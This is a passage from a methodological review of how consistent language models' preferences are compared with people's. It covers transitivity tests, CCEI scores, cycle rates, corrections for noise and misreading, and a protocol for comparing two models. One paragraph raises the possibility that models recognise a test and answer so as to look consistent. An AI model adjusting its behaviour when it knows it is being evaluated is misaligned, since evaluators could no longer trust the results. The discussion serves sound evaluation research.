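p(*xy*) + p(*yz*) − p(*xz*) ≤ 1

This holds because any ranking that puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* also puts *x* above *z*. The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses *x* over *y* 90% of the time, *y* over *z* 90% of the time and *x* over *z* 70% of the time has transitive majorities but fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1.

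When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight people broke the inequality somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The team then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They used an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set in which every gamble had the same expected value, and a third set with prizes such as coffee or paperback vouchers. Only one student broke the inequality significantly, and that student did so in both sets with cash prizes.

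Someone who tosses a coin for every choice still passes the test easily, with a score of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, because their choices look the same as those of someone whose ranking changes at random before every question. The results therefore show that most of the data can be explained without cyclic preferences, but not that people have steady preferences.

Each student answered every question 20 times, giving 200 sets of three raw answers to check for cycles with each kind of gamble. On average, 10.9% of these sets formed a cycle with Tversky's gambles, 11.5% with the equal-value gambles and 2.7% with the vouchers. The first two figures are not far from the 9.7% that noise alone would produce at the reversal rate Spicer and colleagues found. Individual students' rates ranged from 0% to 27.5%, and the student with the highest rate still passed the triangle test.

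Other researchers think some of the intransitivity is real. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Bayesian analyses of four replications of Tversky's experiment. For about a quarter of participants, the analyses gave strong evidence that they did not always have a transitive ranking.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to tell noise from preference. People take longest to choose between options they value almost equally, and noise is most likely to flip those choices. A cycle caused by noise should therefore include at least one slow choice. In one existing data set, people's majority choices formed 20.6% of the possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 54% of the cycles formed. In a second, they formed 15.4% of the possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 90%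 of those.

That count would not rule out the adviser, who could choose quickly every day and still produce a cycle over the term. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter test, meant to rule out changing rankings as well, and still found a substantial number of cycles. A minority of people probably have cyclic preferences over gambles like Tversky's. But he designed those gambles to produce cycles, so the figures probably overstate how often people's everyday choices are intransitive.

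### CCEI scores in three groups of people

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) gave 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, 50 budgets each, one per round. Participants divided tokens between two accounts by clicking a point on a line on a screen. A computer then picked one account at random, and the participant kept the tokens in it. At the end, the team paid each person for one round.

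In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran a shorter version online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The table also includes the Americans who did similar tasks in Chen and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5.

| Group | Budgets per person | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley students and staff | 50 | 0.954 |
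| Dutch adults | 25 | 0.881 |
| US adults, risk tasks in their original wording | 25 | 0.980 |

The human average varies by about 0.1 between groups, while GPT-3.5 scored only 0.018 above the American average. When Chen and colleagues restated the prices, GPT-3.5 scored 0.901, above the Dutch average but below the other two. So whether a model is "more rational than people" can depend on which people we compare it with. The table does not show that Americans are more consistent than the Dutch, because the groups used different interfaces and a Berkeley participant had more opportunities to violate GARP than a Dutch one.

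In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below people with high incomes, and those with less education scored 2.6 points below those with more. Women scored 2.4 points below men, and older people scored 5.1 points below younger ones. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15% to 19% more wealth, even after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics.

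This is evidence that the score reflects something that matters outside the experiment. It doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer, since a trait the survey didn't measure could affect both. A similar check would be useful for language models, because a developer has little reason to care about a model's CCEI if it predicts nothing about the model's work.

The Dutch study also included a way to detect one kind of poor choice that the CCEI misses. Someone who always puts everything in the second account has a CCEI of 1, even when tokens cost more there. Suppose tokens cost 1 in the first account and 2 in the second, and this person spends a budget of 10 on 5 tokens in the second. The same budget would have bought 10 tokens in the first, which would have been plainly better because both accounts were equally likely to pay out.

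To detect this, the team added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped. In this example, the mirror image is 5 tokens in the first account when tokens there cost 2. Each of the two bundles would have cost 5 at the other's prices, so the combined CCEI is 0.5. Across the whole sample, adding the mirror images lowered the average CCEI from 0.881 to 0.733. Experimenters could add mirror images to models' choices too, whenever two goods differ only in their labels.

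People's choices can also be far from perfectly consistent when the options are familiar and they don't have to calculate a budget. In the gift-card experiment, Gerasimou had to remove an average of 10.8 of each participant's 50 choices to make the rest fit a utility function. The least consistent participant needed 28 removals. Simulated choosers who picked at random needed at least 25, and nearly all needed 30 or more.

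### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should answer the same questions, as people and GPT-3.5 did in the study by Chen and colleagues. When Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the risk tasks in 2025, GPT-4o outscored the people in the 2023 study, but it could reread all its earlier answers, while people have to rely on memory.

Psychologists usually try to stop people from remembering their answers. Regenwetter and colleagues put other gambles between repetitions of a pair so that students would be less likely to recall their choices. Starting a new conversation for each question removes a model's memory of its earlier answers, while people may still remember some of theirs and use them to stay consistent. One long conversation with unrelated questions between repetitions would match the human experiments most closely.

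Tiredness may reduce consistency less than one would expect, since the people Spicer and colleagues tested became more consistent over the four rounds. However, they did not choose the gambles with the higher expected value more often. They increasingly followed simple rules instead, so some of the consistency in human data may come from people looking for an easier way to get through a long experiment.

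Matching the stakes is harder. People in these experiments knew that one of their choices would count, though with 200 choices each had only a 1 in 200 chance of being picked. It isn't clear what payment would mean for a model, so experimenters could instead test a group of people without payment and see how much the scores differ.

Excluding participants also affects how consistent people appear. Spicer and colleagues removed people who failed the obvious questions, and Gerasimou removed three who chose everything on every menu. Studies of language models often keep a model that always picks the first option. An average over attentive people will look more consistent than an average over all models, so the same exclusion rule should apply to both.

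People also have no temperature setting. A model that gives one-letter answers, has the same *q* on every pair, and matches the human reversal rate of 19.3% at temperature 1 would reverse itself only about 3% of the time at temperature 0.5. The comparison should therefore use the temperature at which users will run the model.

### One person or a crowd

Researchers can compare twenty answers from one model with twenty answers from one person or with one answer from each of twenty people. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose half of a population always chooses tea and the other half always chooses coffee. Two people drawn at random disagree half the time. A model that answers "tea" in half its runs and "coffee" in the other half is much less consistent than any of these people, but its answers have the same split as the population's.

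The right comparison depends on where the model's variation comes from. If the model has one ranking and sometimes slips, it resembles a noisy person. If its reasoning differs between runs and determines its ranking, it is more like the three travellers. An experimenter could test this by having the model reason about all three cities, copying the conversation at that point, and asking about one pair in each copy. If cycles are common across separate runs but rare among copies of the same run, the model probably has a different transitive ranking in each run.

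The right human comparison also depends on the purpose of the test. For a user who relies on a model as a single adviser, it is one person who answers the same question twice. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey wants its answers to vary as much as the public's do, and would count perfect consistency as a failure.

### Whether people set the standard

Cailloux and Destercke distinguish describing how people choose from working out how they ought to choose. They give the example of a recruiter who discovers that past hiring decisions were biased against a social group. A model that reproduced those decisions would be accurate, but the recruiter would want one that departs from them.

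Treating human consistency as the standard for language models raises the same problem, because people fail some of these tests in predictable ways. In a study described by Cailloux and Destercke, 104 people chose between cleaning a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and cleaning it partially for $250,000, and 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. The models that Ford and colleagues tested also gave conflicting values when the method of asking changed. This fault is less surprising in a model because people share it, but it is still just as much of a problem for software that acts on the answers.

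Human scores are also a poor general minimum, because the harm from inconsistency depends on the decision. Someone who reverses a fifth of their choices between similar gambles loses very little. If a model that approves loans reversed itself that often, many applicants would be accepted or rejected by chance, and the lender could reasonably demand a much lower reversal rate than any person achieves.

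Human scores are most useful as a reference for how difficult the questions are. Suppose a model's answers form a cycle 10% of the time. That rate would be lower than the rates of 10 of the 18 students on the updated version of Tversky's gambles, but higher than the rates of 17 of the 18 on the vouchers.

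## Holding difficulty and comprehension fixed

Experimenters often exclude people who fail obvious questions, but a weak language model that misreads questions usually stays in the sample, and its misreadings can look like disorderly preferences. Suppose two models rank a set of options identically, and each picks the lower-ranked option whenever it misreads a pair. The first reads 80% of pairs correctly and the second 99%. By the formula *q*(1 − *q*), the first has a cycle rate of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the second 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%. Researchers comparing them would conclude that the second model has more orderly preferences, although the two models' preferences are identical.

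The 16% is still the right figure for someone who has to rely on the weak reader, because its choices will form cycles whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since plainer wording would help a model that misreads but not one that has no consistent ranking.

### Checking that a model reads the question

The simplest check is a question with one clearly better option, such as $500 or $300, asked in both orders so that a model that always answers "A" fails half the time. A model that answers 50 such questions without a mistake could still misread nearly 6% of pairs (at 95% confidence), enough to produce a cycle rate of about 5.5%. It takes about 300 questions without a mistake to bring the possible misreading rate down to 1%.

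For nearly every model, Ajayi and colleagues published a check of this kind, the share of direct comparisons in which the model picked the better step of a ladder. Misreading seems to explain little of their main result. Ministral 3B passed 90.8% of the checks and GPT-5.4 without reasoning passed 99.0%, yet Ministral had more curves that never fall (58.2% against 41.3%). Across the 15 configurations with both figures, the correlation is only about 0.15. However, 14 of the 15 passed at least 94% of the checks, so there was little difference in comprehension to detect. The check was also easier than the main task, because two steps of a ladder differ in one property while the main questions compared unrelated statements. A factual question about the pairs in the main task, such as which option affects more people, would be a closer test.

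Someone also has to decide which option is clearly better. Ajayi and colleagues had people review the ladders but left the final screening to GPT-5.5, which comes from the same developer as six of their 16 configurations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when one model graded others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. In the ladder experiment, GPT-5.5 could have kept ladders that it and smaller models from the same developer misread in the same way. Five of the six GPT-5.4 configurations scored below average, so any such bias didn't put them on top, but it could still distort a close comparison.

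Sometimes the experimenter's software misreads the answer. In one of Dragonevskiy's formats, an answer label was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the recorded answers, and he had to discard the run. His filter for unusable answers missed the fault, and he found it only when he compared formats. A cycle count would also have missed it, because reversing every answer leaves the number of cycles unchanged.

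### Dropping misread questions

If we drop the questions each model misreads, we score the two models on different questions. The weaker model is left with mostly short, plain questions, and if the options in those are also far apart in value, it will have few cycles for that reason alone. Dragonevskiy's filter removed 27% of the question sets for SmolLM3, so its score may reflect an easier set of questions.

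Keeping only the options that both models understand makes the tests equal, but it discards much of the data. If 58 of 100 options are kept, only 19% of the possible sets of three remain. The comparison then covers only material that the weaker model can handle, and the two models may differ least on that material. Screening also changes the subject matter. Ajayi and colleagues started from 510 outcomes and ended with 100 ladders, 29 of them about US politics.

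The decision to drop a question must not depend on the answers we want to score. If an experimenter removed every pair that produced a cycle, assuming the model must have misread it, every model would get a perfect score.

It helps to report results with and without the dropped questions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this for 15 models acting as agents. One of their benchmarks was τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised accuracy for all the models but did not reliably change how consistent the agents were between runs.

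### Matching on a model's own accuracy

A model's answers vary most on questions it gets right about half the time, and these questions differ between models. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the largest model reasons about them. This can therefore distort a comparison with smaller models, which may get some of the same questions wrong in the same way every time.

Results from Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the problem. They ran each task five times and computed

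Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never completes it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On GAIA, a benchmark with three difficulty levels, consistency typically rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell steadily for others. Differences in ability could explain both patterns. An agent whose success rate drops from 95% on easy tasks to 50% on hard ones goes from 0.81 to 0, while one that drops from 50% to 5% goes from 0 to 0.81. On the hard tasks, the weaker agent looks far more consistent because it nearly always fails.

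The team intended its measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one still partly depends on it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time overall cannot score below 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1.

Matching the models on accuracy removes this advantage, provided that we match their average accuracy over a group of tasks. Matching them on each task would also remove any difference in consistency, because a task has only two outcomes and its success rate determines the chance that two runs differ. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a group of ten tasks. One always completes the same seven, and the other completes each task in 70% of its runs. The agents are equally accurate but differ in consistency. Two runs of the first never differ on a task, while two runs of the second differ 42% of the time.

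Designers of school tests use a similar method to find questions that are unfair to one group. They compare pupils from different groups who have the same total score. Matching may mean that the two models are tested on different tasks, since the questions on which a small model scores 70% will usually be easier than those on which a large model does. Questions about preferences have no right answer, so the experimenter would have to match on factual questions about the same options.

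Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. That is plausible, especially as the paper's overall consistency score also covers the order of an agent's actions and the cost of each run, so an agent that alternates between two good methods scores lower. Another possible explanation is that small models fail consistently, and matched groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

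### Subtracting noise

Asking a model the same question twice shows how much its answers vary when nothing else changes. If every pair is equally noisy, noise alone makes the cycle rate half the reversal rate, as it does for people. The table shows this correction for the two readers and for a weak reader that misreads the same pairs every time.

| Reader | Pairs misread | Observed cycle rate | Repeats that disagree | Cycle rate expected from noise | Excess |
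|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A different 1% each time | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0 |
| Weak | A different 20% each time | 16% | 32% | 16% | 0 |
| Weak | The same 20% every time | 16% | 0% | 0% | 16 points |

The correction works for the first two readers, whose scores now match as they should. It fails for the third, because a consistent misreading looks like a preference. Exact repeats therefore can't replace comprehension checks, and they provide little information at temperature 0.

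Halving the reversal rate misestimates how often noise alone produces cycles when some pairs are noisier than others. For a chooser who follows a fixed ranking 80% of the time for neighbouring options and 95% of the time for the outer pair, it gives about 12%, when the true rate is 7%. Subtracting this estimate could hide 5 percentage points of real disorder. It is safer to estimate each pair's reliability separately, simulate a chooser with one fixed ranking and those reliabilities, and subtract the simulated cycle rate. Estimating the reliabilities takes many repeats. With only five runs per task, for example, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 on the consistency score above, when its true score is 0.

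Extra repeats cannot make up for a shortage of questions, though. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample sizes around independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the raw number of responses. The usual adjustment, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives it, is to divide the number of responses by the design effect:

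Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of responses in a cluster of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With 25 responses per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Cycles are not independent either. In a group of ten options, each pair belongs to eight sets of three, so one misread pair can create eight cycles.

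### Reasoning, temperature and format

Both models should run with the same reasoning budget, temperature and answer format, though this isn't always possible. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, but reasoning models didn't offer that setting, so the team left them at their providers' defaults. Models with the same reasoning budget can also reason for different lengths. In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, the share of error from variance depended much more on how long a model happened to reason than on its budget, so experimenters should record how long each model reasoned.

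Reasoning is also hard to separate from capability in existing data, because the more capable models that Wang and colleagues tested were mostly the reasoning models. They analysed reasoning and non-reasoning models separately when they studied how strongly models avoid tedious tasks. Doing the same for cycle rates would show whether the trend holds among reasoning models.

Identical settings may suit one model better than the other and differ from what users choose. A second run at each model's default settings would show whether this changes how the models rank. If it does, neither model is more orderly in general.

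### When ability makes choices look orderly

A capable model's preferences can also look more orderly than they are. If the model always picks the option that affects more people, its choices will contain no cycles, while those of a weaker model that applies the same rule carelessly will contain many. Similarly, confident but uninformative forecasts can have a low Dutch-book profit.

On the behavioural reading, a rule that a model follows everywhere is its preference. A rule that it follows only in the test, such as comparing the numbers in two one-line descriptions, is weak evidence of how it chooses during other work. An experimenter can look for the simplest rule that predicts most of the model's answers, then count cycles among options that the rule can't rank, for instance because they all affect the same number of people.

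A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models often do, but they consider this a smaller threat in their study because models had to start on the task they chose and most of the choices had no obvious right answer. The lack of an obvious right answer is good evidence against models faking a particular preference. It is weaker evidence against models trying to look consistent, since a model can answer consistently without knowing which answer is right. To do so across separate conversations, though, it would need a rule it could apply to each question alone.

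A related problem is that newer models may have been trained on the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025. Using new outcomes would avoid this. Putting some of the choices inside ordinary tasks, as Trhlik and colleagues did, would show whether a model's cycle rate rises when the question looks less like a test.

### Twenty models are not twenty observations

Related models tend to behave alike, so a study of many models also has less independent information than its model count suggests. The 20 models in Wang and colleagues' sample came from ten providers, with four each from OpenAI and Anthropic and three from Google. If scores within a provider have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for clusters of two is 1.5, and the sample gives about as much information as 13 independent models.

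That is a rough guide, since the formula is for averages, not correlations. With 13 models, the correlation of −0.67 between capability and the Quora cycle rate would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.89 to −0.19, instead of −0.86 to −0.32, so the trend would still be significant. The correlation of −0.60 without the strongly position-biased models would be borderline significant.

Models from different families may be related too. Researchers who use panels of models as judges have measured how often the judges make the same mistakes.

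| Study | Models | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.18 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.51 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) | 5 | about 1.6 |

In the panel of ten, neither model family, prompt style nor training seed simply explained the shared errors. One likely source is that models learn from each other. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that newer models derive partly from older ones, sometimes by design and sometimes because developers can't easily filter generated text out of their training data. Discounts based on shared errors don't carry over directly to cycle rates, because two models can make the same mistakes and still differ in how orderly their choices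 are. But they suggest that sampling one model per company would not guarantee independence.

Linguists face the same difficulty with related languages. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) describes three remedies: sample one language per family, include the family as a random effect, or model the whole family tree. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses the second and splits each language's value into a part that its family shares and a part of its own. For language models, the equivalent would be

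Score = *a* + *b* × capability + family effect + the model's own deviation

Here *b* is the trend that remains after allowing for family. Estimating it well requires several models from each family, but five of the ten providers in Wang and colleagues' sample supplied only one. A family tree also fits languages better than models, since developers can train a model on a competitor's output. A cruder check is to leave out one family at a time. Wang and colleagues did this for the correlation between capability and avoiding tedious tasks, which was still 0.49 at its lowest, when they left out the Gemini models.

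Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes differences between companies, but the small models may be distilled, meaning they learned from the large ones. Ajayi and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell what scale causes. A distilled model that chooses as consistently as its teacher may have copied that consistency, so the match would not show that size is irrelevant. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also differ along with size. Wang and colleagues found that preferences on occupational tasks tended to be similar among weak models and among strong models, and suggest that the two groups may have had different kinds of training. To isolate size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, with the same post-training and no distillation.

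### A protocol for comparing two models

The steps below compare two models on their cycle rates. Most of them would also work for other criteria.

1. Write down the claim before collecting answers, for example that model B has fewer cycles than model A after allowing for misreading and noise. Fix the scoring rule and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Choose models that fit the claim. A claim about size needs two models with the same training data and post-training, neither of them distilled from a larger model. With any other pair, limit the conclusion to those two models.
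3. Write 20 groups of ten new options. Add about 300 checks with one clearly better option, in the same style and length as the real questions, and some factual questions about the real pairs. Have people confirm the answers, or use a judge model related to neither of the two.
4. Give both models the same reasoning budget, temperature and answer format, and start a new conversation for every question. Plan a second run at each model's default settings.
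5. Run the checks first. Drop options that either model often misreads, report how many were lost, and score the full set as well.
6. Ask about each of the 900 pairs within the groups 20 times, ten in each order, which makes 18,000 answers per model. Reword a sample of the pairs to look for misreadings that exact repeats can't reveal.
7. Calculate each model's cycle rate and subtract the rate of a simulated chooser that has one fixed ranking and the same reliability on each pair. Publish the raw rates next to the corrected ones.
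8. Look for a simple rule that predicts the answers, and count cycles where the rule gives no verdict. Put some of the pairs inside ordinary tasks and see whether either model's cycle rate changes.
9. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the models by resampling whole groups of options, not single answers. Claim a difference only if the interval excludes zero and the sign is the same under both settings, with and without the dropped options.

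## Why the measures can disagree about the same models

A comparison that follows every step of this protocol shows only how the models' cycle rates compare. Another team could test the same two models just as carefully on a different criterion and get the opposite ranking, because few of the criteria imply one another, and the implications that do exist hold only under certain conditions.

### Links that hold

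Preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive exactly when some utility function ranks the options in the same order. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, Cardiff gets a utility of 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1.

A second link connects transitivity to the cycle rate. If a chooser strictly prefers one option in every pair and has no cycles of three options, its preferences form a ranking, because any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If W beats Y, then W, Y and Z form a cycle. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle.

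This link fails when some pairs are missing. With no answer for W and Y or for X and Z, the cycle of four contains no cycle of three. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, allow for this by checking larger sets of options. The link also fails when preferences have gaps. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but has a gap between Cardiff and Amsterdam, violates transitivity without having a cycle. EJT points out that Steve Omohundro, in a 2007 paper, ignored completeness and so mistakenly treated the absence of cycles as transitivity.

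A strict preference cycle leads to a money pump if the chooser considers each offer by itself and will pay a little for whatever it prefers. If either condition fails, the chooser may keep its money.

Cycles are also linked to how consistently a model repeats its answers. If a model follows one fixed ranking with the same reliability on every pair, its cycle rate and reversal rate must rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation of this kind, with fewer cycles in models whose answers agreed more often across ten reasoned attempts.

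### Six programs that book trips

Outside these conditions, a model can score well on one criterion and poorly on another. Suppose a client wants the cheapest trip, and Cardiff is cheaper than Amsterdam, which is cheaper than Bangkok. Six programs each choose between two cities at a time, shown in random order. Within a session, a trader can also offer swaps one at a time, and a program pays 1 coin for each swap it accepts.

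The program with gaps has no preference between any two cities, so it tosses a coin when it has to choose. When trading, it never accepts anything worse than what it has already turned down.

| Program | Cycle rate, one session | Cycle rate, separate sessions | Decisiveness | Same city in both orders | Same answer next session | Share of error from variance | Loses to a pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
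| Picks the city listed first | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Follows a fixed cycle (Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam over Cardiff) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Draws a new strict ranking each session | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | No |
| Has gaps and trades cautiously | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | No |
| Always picks the dearest trip | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | No |
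| Picks the cheaper trip 99% of the time | 1% | 1% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% | Rarely |

Decisiveness here covers both orders and many sessions, while the order test is run within one session. The share of error from variance uses Brier scoring and repeats each question word for word in new sessions.

The program with the fixed cycle has the worst possible cycle rate but perfect scores for decisiveness, order and repetition. None of its error comes from variance, because it makes the same mistakes every time, picking Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff. An experimenter who only repeated questions, or only swapped the order, would find nothing wrong with it.

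The program that picks the first city also gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated in the same order. Its cycles come entirely from the random order in which the cities are listed. If the experimenter always listed them alphabetically, the program would choose Amsterdam over Bangkok and Cardiff, and Bangkok over Cardiff. Its cycle rate would fall to 0% and its decisiveness would rise to 100% without any change to the program.

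The program that redraws its ranking and the program with gaps have the same scores in every column that compares separate sessions, so an experimenter who starts a new conversation for each question can't tell them apart. An experimenter who asks about all three cities in one session can, because the program that redraws its ranking never produces a cycle there, while the program with gaps produces one a quarter of the time. The program with gaps also avoids the pump, even though its preferences are incomplete.

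The last two rows pose the biggest problem for anyone who wants a single score. The program that always picks the most expensive trip scores perfectly on every measure, even though it gives the client the wrong trip every time. The program that nearly always picks the cheaper trip scores slightly worse on most measures and has the highest share of error from variance in the table.

### Whether real models redraw their rankings

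Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models resemble the program with the changing ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings of the question and both orders of the items. Two tasks had right answers. One asked which US city has more people, and the other asked which isotope has the longer half-life. The remaining two asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit.

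In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The team's test was stricter than checking for such cycles. It requires that if a model picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* at least half the time, it picks *x* over *z* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A model with one ranking and equal, independent noise on every option always passes. Nearly every combination of model and task failed, and the failures remained when the team analysed each combination of wording and order separately.

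The researchers then fitted a mixture in which the model draws one of several rankings before it chooses. The mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did.

A single ranking can still fail this test if some options are noisier than others. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have average values of 2, 1 and 0, the first two have a variance of 0.1, and *z* has a variance of 10. A chooser picks *x* over *y* 99% of the time, *y* over *z* 62% of the time and *x* over *z* 74% of the time. The majority choices form a ranking, but they fail the test because 74% is less than 99%. Mazeika and colleagues gave each option its own variance, so their model allows this pattern. The model doesn't allow a majority cycle like the one with the athlete, but the statistic that Chawla and colleagues report combines both kinds of violation.

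The mixture can also produce several rankings for reasons other than conflicting values. It used the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, compared with 2.4 on the moral dilemmas. Cities have only one true order by population, so patchy knowledge seems a likelier explanation than conflicting values. The 4.9 is uncertain, because the method recovered up to four rankings well from artificial data but did worse with five.

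### Correlations between scores

Constructed programs show that the measures can disagree, but real models might still tend to do well or badly on all of them. Few studies score the same models on several measures, and those that do provide little evidence of this tendency.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and earlier. The models judged which of two summaries was better organized, which of two documents was more relevant to a search and which of two events came first. The team computed three scores:

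- **Transitivity:** the share of sets of five items that contain no cycle
- **Order:** the share of pairs where the model gives the same verdict after the items swap places
- **Negation:** the share of pairs where the verdict reverses when the question does, for example from "better" to "worse"

The correlations below show how the transitivity score relates to the other two scores across the ten models. They are calculated from the scores for answers without reasoning.

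| Task | Transitivity and order | Transitivity and negation |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Documents | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Events | 0.56 | 0.15 |

With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The link with order may be real but modest, while the link with negation looks close to zero. Mistral 7B's choices had no cycle in 95% of the sets of five summaries, compared with about 12% for random choices. But it scored 60% on order and 51% on negation, where random choices would score 50% on both.

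Turning on reasoning could also raise one consistency score and lower another. When DeepSeek's chat model reasoned about the summaries, its order score rose from 73% to 76%, but its transitivity score fell from 93% to 79%.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports six diagnostics for 12 models. In its table, the score for ignoring an irrelevant third portfolio has a correlation of only about 0.24 with the score for treating identical portfolios alike, or 0.42 by rank. Neither correlation is significant, though Buchanan and Foster write that the two scores covary strongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 for treating identical portfolios alike and 0.802 for ignoring an irrelevant one, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. Some correlation would be expected anyway, because both scores fall as a model's log-odds move further apart, so decisive models score lower on both.

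Two scores can even be negatively correlated when they come from the same answers. In the ladder experiment, Ajayi and colleagues found that the share of curves that never fall had a correlation of 0.81 with how well a fitted model predicted held-out choices. The correlation between that share and the share of curves with a significant upward trend is −0.54, calculated from their results for the 16 configurations. Flat curves explain much of this negative correlation, because they count toward the first share but not the second.

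The most extreme case is GLM-4.5 without post-training. Only 10% of its curves never fell, the lowest share, but 87% had a significant upward trend, the second-highest share. The team read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting 20 answers, so its curves rarely contained exact ties, and even a tiny dip counted as a fall. Leaving this model out weakens the negative correlation to −0.47, just short of significance with 15 configurations.

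### Where opposite verdicts come from

The program that always picks the most expensive trip looks perfectly consistent if we compare its choices with each other, but does very badly if we compare them with what the client wanted. Preference studies usually make the first comparison, while studies of errors make the second. A model can improve on one without improving on the other, because it can rank options consistently and still rank them wrongly.

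Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, found a milder version in real models. They gave six models a published survey about cleaner water and had them advise a household on whether to vote for an annual tax to pay for it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every check from economic theory that the data could test, such as supporting the tax less often as it rose and valuing a larger improvement at least as highly as a smaller one. But for a household earning $75,000, the values implied by their votes averaged about four and six times the human averages. These values also grew at least in proportion to income, while people's values usually grow much more slowly. Human answers are also an imperfect standard, so the gap does not prove that the models were wrong, but it shows that passing the internal checks does not determine how large a model's values are.

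The choice of denominator can also change whether a program looks consistent. The program that picks the cheaper trip 99% of the time looks almost perfectly consistent if we divide changed answers by all answers, but the least consistent of the six if we divide variance by error.

Researchers also have to decide what a 50/50 split means before they can score it. In the table, one program splits evenly because of the listing order, another because its ranking changes, and a third because of a gap. Indifference could also produce an even split. The same split can count as acceptable indifference in one study and get the worst possible score for decisiveness in another.

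The same question arises when splits are less even. Chawla and colleagues allow for a model that tosses a coin on some choices and follows a ranking on the rest. If it tosses a coin a fifth of the time and otherwise always follows its ranking, it picks the higher option 90% of the time. Under an ordinary random utility model, the same 90% would mean that the two options are fairly close in value. Pairs that are far apart in value would distinguish the two explanations, because the rate would stay at 90% with coin tosses but approach 100% under random utility.

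Finally, how coherent a model appears depends on the questions it is asked. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas, city populations and half-lives, but it needed the equivalent of about three for jokes. It would have ranked as the steadiest of the seven models in a study limited to moral dilemmas, but next to last in one limited to jokes.

Asking for the same value in a different way can have a similar effect. In the first round of the water survey, Alexander and Kling got a "yes" from Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 600 votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When they instead asked for the highest acceptable tax, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household now earned $100,000.

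If we repeated only the yes/no question, Haiku would look perfectly stable. It would also fail few of the other checks, because the researchers could not score a comparison when both values lay above the top tax. They did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so Haiku's answers could reflect a habit of saying yes, like the program that picks the first city.

### The published disagreement over scale

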